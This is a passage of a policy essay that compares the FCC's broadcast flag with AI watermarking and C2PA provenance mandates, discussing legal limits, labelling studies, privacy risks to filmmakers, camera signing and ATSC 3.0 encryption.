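The Constitution also limits state laws that discriminate against or excessively burden interstate commerce. That limit is probably a weaker objection to the camera rule, because the rule treats manufacturers from every state alike. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on pork sold in the state even though most of the farms that had to change were elsewhere.

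A law that made phones block marked AI content would be much harder to defend than any of these disclosure duties. It would keep people from seeing or sharing lawful speech because someone used AI to make it, and the state would have to explain why disclosing that was not enough. If a state law restricted copying, as the flag rule did, federal copyright law might also override it.

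## The practical arguments against device mandates, applied to AI watermarks

Opponents of the broadcast flag argued that it would fail to stop copying, give incumbents control over product design, obstruct lawful uses and address a problem that might never arise. Critics of AI watermarks raise similar objections, but few people seem to have made the comparison. Harold Feld of Public Knowledge cites the 2005 ruling only on the FCC's authority over AI. EFF fought the flag and has also argued against watermarking AI output, but that argument doesn't mention the flag. The writer Cory Doctorow, who worked for EFF in 2002 and put his name to its objections to the flag, does not seem to have used the flag against AI watermarks either. Each of the four objections still needs to be tested separately against AI watermarks.

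### One unmarked copy

Once one person with an older tuner card had put a flagged drama online, everyone else could have downloaded it without defeating any protection. The FCC's "speed bump" would therefore have done little to slow file-sharing.

AI marking has more gaps than the broadcast flag did. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, which gives the user control over the marking step. *Beyond Watermarks*, from the think tank Council on Foreign Relations, describes research on building watermarks into the weights of open text models, but notes that some open models do not mark their output.

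*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) tested 50 image generators before the EU's marking requirement took effect and found machine-readable marks in images from only 19. Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models marked their images, compared with two of the ten systems on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Apps built on another company's model often produced unmarked images even when that company marked images in its own product.

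More generators probably mark their output now. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues made 17 images and videos with ten popular AI tools in September 2026, and 15 of the files carried detectable signals. They then posted the files on four social networks. A day later, the networks had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads. Earlier in 2026, the publication Indicator ran a similar test using only Google, Meta and OpenAI models and got lower results.

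| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's test | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 |

The networks also stripped most of the signals from the files, but not the ones that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools look for. California's ban on knowingly stripping provenance data had not yet taken effect.

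Labelling was worse for the posts that matter most. The researchers searched for terms such as "flood", "war" and "trump", examined 400 of the results and judged 43 to be deepfakes. Only 14 of those had a platform label. The sample is small, and because the researchers counted only clear cases, they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

The best reply is that gaps do less damage to a labelling scheme than to copy control. A leaked copy of a drama can replace all the protected ones, whereas an unmarked fake does not remove the mark from any other picture. If a network labels six out of ten AI images, its users still learn that those six are AI-generated. Most people who make AI images use popular products and have no reason to hide that the images are AI-generated. Those products mark a great deal of content. Google, for example, has put its SynthID watermark on more than 100 billion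 items, according to *Dream machine* (2026). Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, accepted that a motivated person could degrade a watermark but thought making evasion harder was a realistic goal.

This reply works for casual images, but less well for the deception that lawmakers worry about. EFF points out that a government running a disinformation campaign can build its own models and is unlikely to watermark their output. Partial labelling may also do harm. Rijsbosch and colleagues review several user studies which found that labels help people recognise AI content, but also others which found that labels can make people more likely to believe misleading AI content that is unlabelled.

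### Permission to build

EFF warned on a campaign page that the flag would give Hollywood and federal officials a "veto over innovative devices". This was a fair description of the FCC's approval process. The robustness rule was also hard for open-source software to meet, because anyone can modify it. In *The Broadcast Flag*, the lawyer Wendy Seltzer described building a high-definition video recorder "just to beat the flag mandate".

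Neither California nor the EU requires approval for devices that open AI images. The C2PA standard is open and royalty-free, so an independent programmer can write software that reads its records.

It is harder to create a record that other people's software will trust. Katz explains that certificate authorities vet the companies that sign files, and that an official C2PA list determines which authorities are accepted. A small developer could follow the standard correctly and still find that other products don't recognise its signature. The coalition behind C2PA consists mainly of technology and news media companies, according to *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (2025), in which the human rights group WITNESS draws on its experience as a participant. Katz suggests that libraries, archives and museums could help decide whom to trust.

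Watermarks can give their owners even more control. EFF argues that a public detector helps people evade detection, while a secret one forces everybody to send files, perhaps including private messages, to the company that owns the watermark. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) adds that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires no common test of watermarks, no independent audit and no detector outside the vendor's control. Roughly 190 signatories of the EU code have promised to supply detection systems, but outsiders may struggle to check the accuracy of those systems. Google is extending SynthID to OpenAI and other companies, which could reduce the number of separate detectors people need but make them more dependent on Google.

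Still, this is milder than the control the flag rule created. A photo app that ignores C2PA can open, edit and send any picture, and a developer whose signature goes unrecognised loses credibility but can still sell the app. The objection would be much stronger if a law barred phones from opening or sharing files without a recognised signature.

### Assisted writing and anonymous footage

Copy control can block lawful uses, as the librarian's affidavit in *American Library* showed. Disclosure restricts people much less, since they can still print, email or quote a marked essay and play a marked video. The harm comes from what other people conclude from the mark, or from what else the record reveals.

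The clearest example of the first kind of harm comes from watermarking text, which the EU's marking duty covers but California's does not. Text watermarking slightly raises the odds that a model will choose certain words, so that software with the key can recognise the pattern in a long enough passage. After Anthropic explained how it watermarks text in August 2026, Mike Masnick argued in Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) that a watermark reduces very different uses of AI to a single yes-or-no label. He expected people hostile to AI to use watermarks against writers who had done nothing wrong.

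The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) gives the example of a non-native English speaker who spends a week on research, builds the argument, checks the evidence and then asks an AI system to make the prose sound natural. The system may end up choosing every word, so a watermark would correctly show that AI was involved but not who did the thinking. The AI Act exempts systems that assist with standard editing, but a complete rewrite may go beyond that.

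Supporters can reply that a university or employer that treats a watermark as proof of cheating should change its own rules. That is right in principle, but it does little to help someone who has already been accused. It is unclear how often such accusations will happen. Masnick wrote less than three weeks after the EU duty began, so he was making a forecast, much as the FCC did.

The second kind of harm can affect people who have never used AI. In July 2026 WITNESS published *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, which sets out seven scenarios in which provenance records expose people. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) quotes one of them, about a documentary filmmaker whose distributors require her to use C2PA software. She enters her name during setup, and the software attaches her account details to every file she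 exports. Later she films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising without official recognition. She tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but the file contains her name.

The scenario is invented, though WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026) says around thirty experts reviewed the report. WITNESS also warns that a government could make journalists register their identity before their work could carry verified credentials, without changing the C2PA specifications. Even checking a file could create a record of who looked at it.

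C2PA has some privacy protections. Katz notes that most fields are optional, that people can redact sensitive ones and that certificates can be pseudonymous. California's camera rule does not require the owner's name, and manufacturers may let users turn the feature off. But the filmmaker could have turned hers off too, in an advanced settings panel she had never opened, so safe defaults would have protected her better.

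Social networks remove metadata from uploads, which protects users, partly by accident. EFF says one reason they do this is to stop people from unintentionally revealing their location. A duty to preserve provenance data could weaken that protection unless it excludes personal details. In WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design*, lead author Jacobo Castellanos still calls provenance "a key tool for reclaiming trust", but wants safeguards built in now.

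### What happened to television, and what deepfakes have done

*Comments of Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2002) argued that the flag mandate addressed a problem that did not exist. The FCC, by contrast, predicted that studios would abandon free television without the flag, and the years after 2005 tested that prediction.

The court struck the rule down before it took effect, and the major networks do not appear to have withdrawn high-definition programmes as a result. They kept broadcasting prime-time dramas and major sporting events in high definition, and full-power stations completed the switch to digital in June 2009. Some valuable programmes did move to pay television, such as *Monday Night Football*, which went from ABC to ESPN in 2006. But the league had announced that move before the ruling, and NBC began showing Sunday night games free the same season. The studios' fear of piracy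 was reasonable, since people did copy television programmes online in these years, but the FCC's forecast of how the studios would respond looks wrong.

The case for AI marks depends less on forecasts, because deepfakes have already hurt people. Katz gives three examples:

- Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fabricated recording appeared to catch a leading candidate discussing how to rig the vote.
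- In 2024, pornographic deepfakes of Taylor Swift drew more than 45 million views on X in less than a day.
- In 2025, an elderly woman in Ontario lost her life savings to a scam that began with a fake video of Canada's prime minister.

Katz says provenance metadata might have reduced the harm in each case. This is plausible for the scam, if the criminals had used a tool that marked its output and Facebook had displayed a warning. It is much less plausible for the Swift images, which would have been degrading even with a prominent AI label. Removing such images addresses that kind of harm more directly than labeling them does.

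The scale of the problem is also disputed. The deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found had a median of 160,000 views, and some showed fabricated war footage, but view counts don't measure how many people were fooled. Masnick thinks the fear has been largely overhyped and that people have correctly identified most AI-modified content. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) cites the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote, who calls the more alarming accounts an "epistemic apocalypse narrative". The harm is much better established than the one the FCC predicted, but it is still speculative how much of it labels would prevent.

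### Signing real footage

People can also exploit the fear of deepfakes by dismissing genuine recordings as fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend. Masnick considers this a bigger problem than deepfakes themselves, though the excuse usually fails. WITNESS sees more danger in it because people dismiss real footage of atrocities in the conflicts it documents.

Marking AI output helps little here, since the lack of an AI mark does not prove that a video is real. A camera that signs its recordings can provide better evidence. The position paper *On-Device Watermarking* (2025) argues for focusing on these signatures because all real video starts with a physical sensor, where a manufacturer can build in the signing. EFF has doubts about AI watermarks but calls this approach "more workable" because publishers want to keep a mark that helps show their pictures are real. Television owners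 had the opposite incentive under the flag rule, because it only limited what their sets could do.

Signed records could also be useful in court. Katz describes a draft federal evidence rule under which someone who claims a recording is a deepfake would first have to produce enough evidence to support that finding. The other side would then have to show that the recording was more likely than not authentic, which a valid signature from the camera would help them do.

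Leica, Sony and Canon have built C2PA signing into cameras, and Google has built it into the Pixel 10 phone, but Apple has not committed to it. A signature also proves only that a camera recorded something, not that the scene was genuine. Sony therefore records depth information that can reveal when a camera has photographed a flat screen. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) argues that the C2PA specifications still fall short.

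Old tuner cards let their owners escape the broadcast flag, but old phones create a different problem because the genuine footage they record has no signature. Katz expects unsigned material to attract more suspicion as signing spreads, and regards this as a benefit. But the suspicion would also fall on witnesses with cheap phones and on people who turn signing off for their own safety.

### Encryption in the newer broadcast standard

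Television eventually got device restrictions like those the court struck down, through private licensing. ATSC 3.0, marketed as NextGen TV, is a newer broadcast standard that the FCC has allowed stations to adopt voluntarily since 2017. Many of these stations encrypt their programmes. To get the decryption keys that a television or tuner needs to show them, a manufacturer must accept the terms of a private body, the ATSC 3.0 Security Authority. Those terms can restrict what the device does with a recording.

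In 2003, the FCC objected to encryption because it would make existing sets useless without new equipment. That objection had less force for ATSC 3.0, since viewers needed new receivers anyway. *American Library* does not bar ATSC 3.0 encryption, because broadcasters impose the restrictions by contract, not under an agency's order. A manufacturer that bypassed the encryption would risk violating the Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

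When broadcasters asked the FCC to make the transition to NextGen TV mandatory, opponents objected to a "DRM-enforced, industry-controlled broadcast ecosystem" in comments published by EFF (2025). In 2026, the station owner Weigel Broadcasting said NextGen TV threatened emergency alerts, but the Security Authority (A3SA) blamed how two devices had implemented the encryption (Winslow, 2026, *A3SA Disputes Weigel Assertions that NextGen TV Threatens EAS*).

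SiliconDust, which makes television tuners, then urged the FCC to have stations turn off encryption during a nationwide alert test (Kurz, 2026, *SiliconDust Continues Push for Dropping 3.0 Encryption During Nationwide EAS Test*). The AWARN Alliance, which promotes emergency alerts over ATSC 3.0, called the request "inappropriate" (Kurz, 2026, *AWARN*). After the test, SiliconDust said that three services had turned encryption off but most encrypted services had not (Radio & Television Business Report, 2026, *Silicondust*).

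AI provenance requirements could spread in the same way. The filmmaker in the WITNESS scenario uses C2PA software because her distributors insist on it, not because of any law. An app store could refuse photo apps that do not check for AI marks, and neither *American Library* nor the First Amendment would prevent this, because both limit the government.

The FCC does not appear to have decided whether to restrict encryption in ATSC 3.0. On 2 December 2026, Chairman Carr said the agency was not "all in" on the standard and was also considering 5G broadcasting, an auction of broadcasters' spectrum or doing nothing (Tayloe and Daneman, *Carr*, 2026). Broadcasters want the FCC to finish the ATSC 3.0 rules in 2027 and set a date for ending the older standard, ATSC 1.0. Many viewers can still watch the same stations unencrypted on ATSC 1.0, so ending it would make them much more dependent on licensed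 devices.
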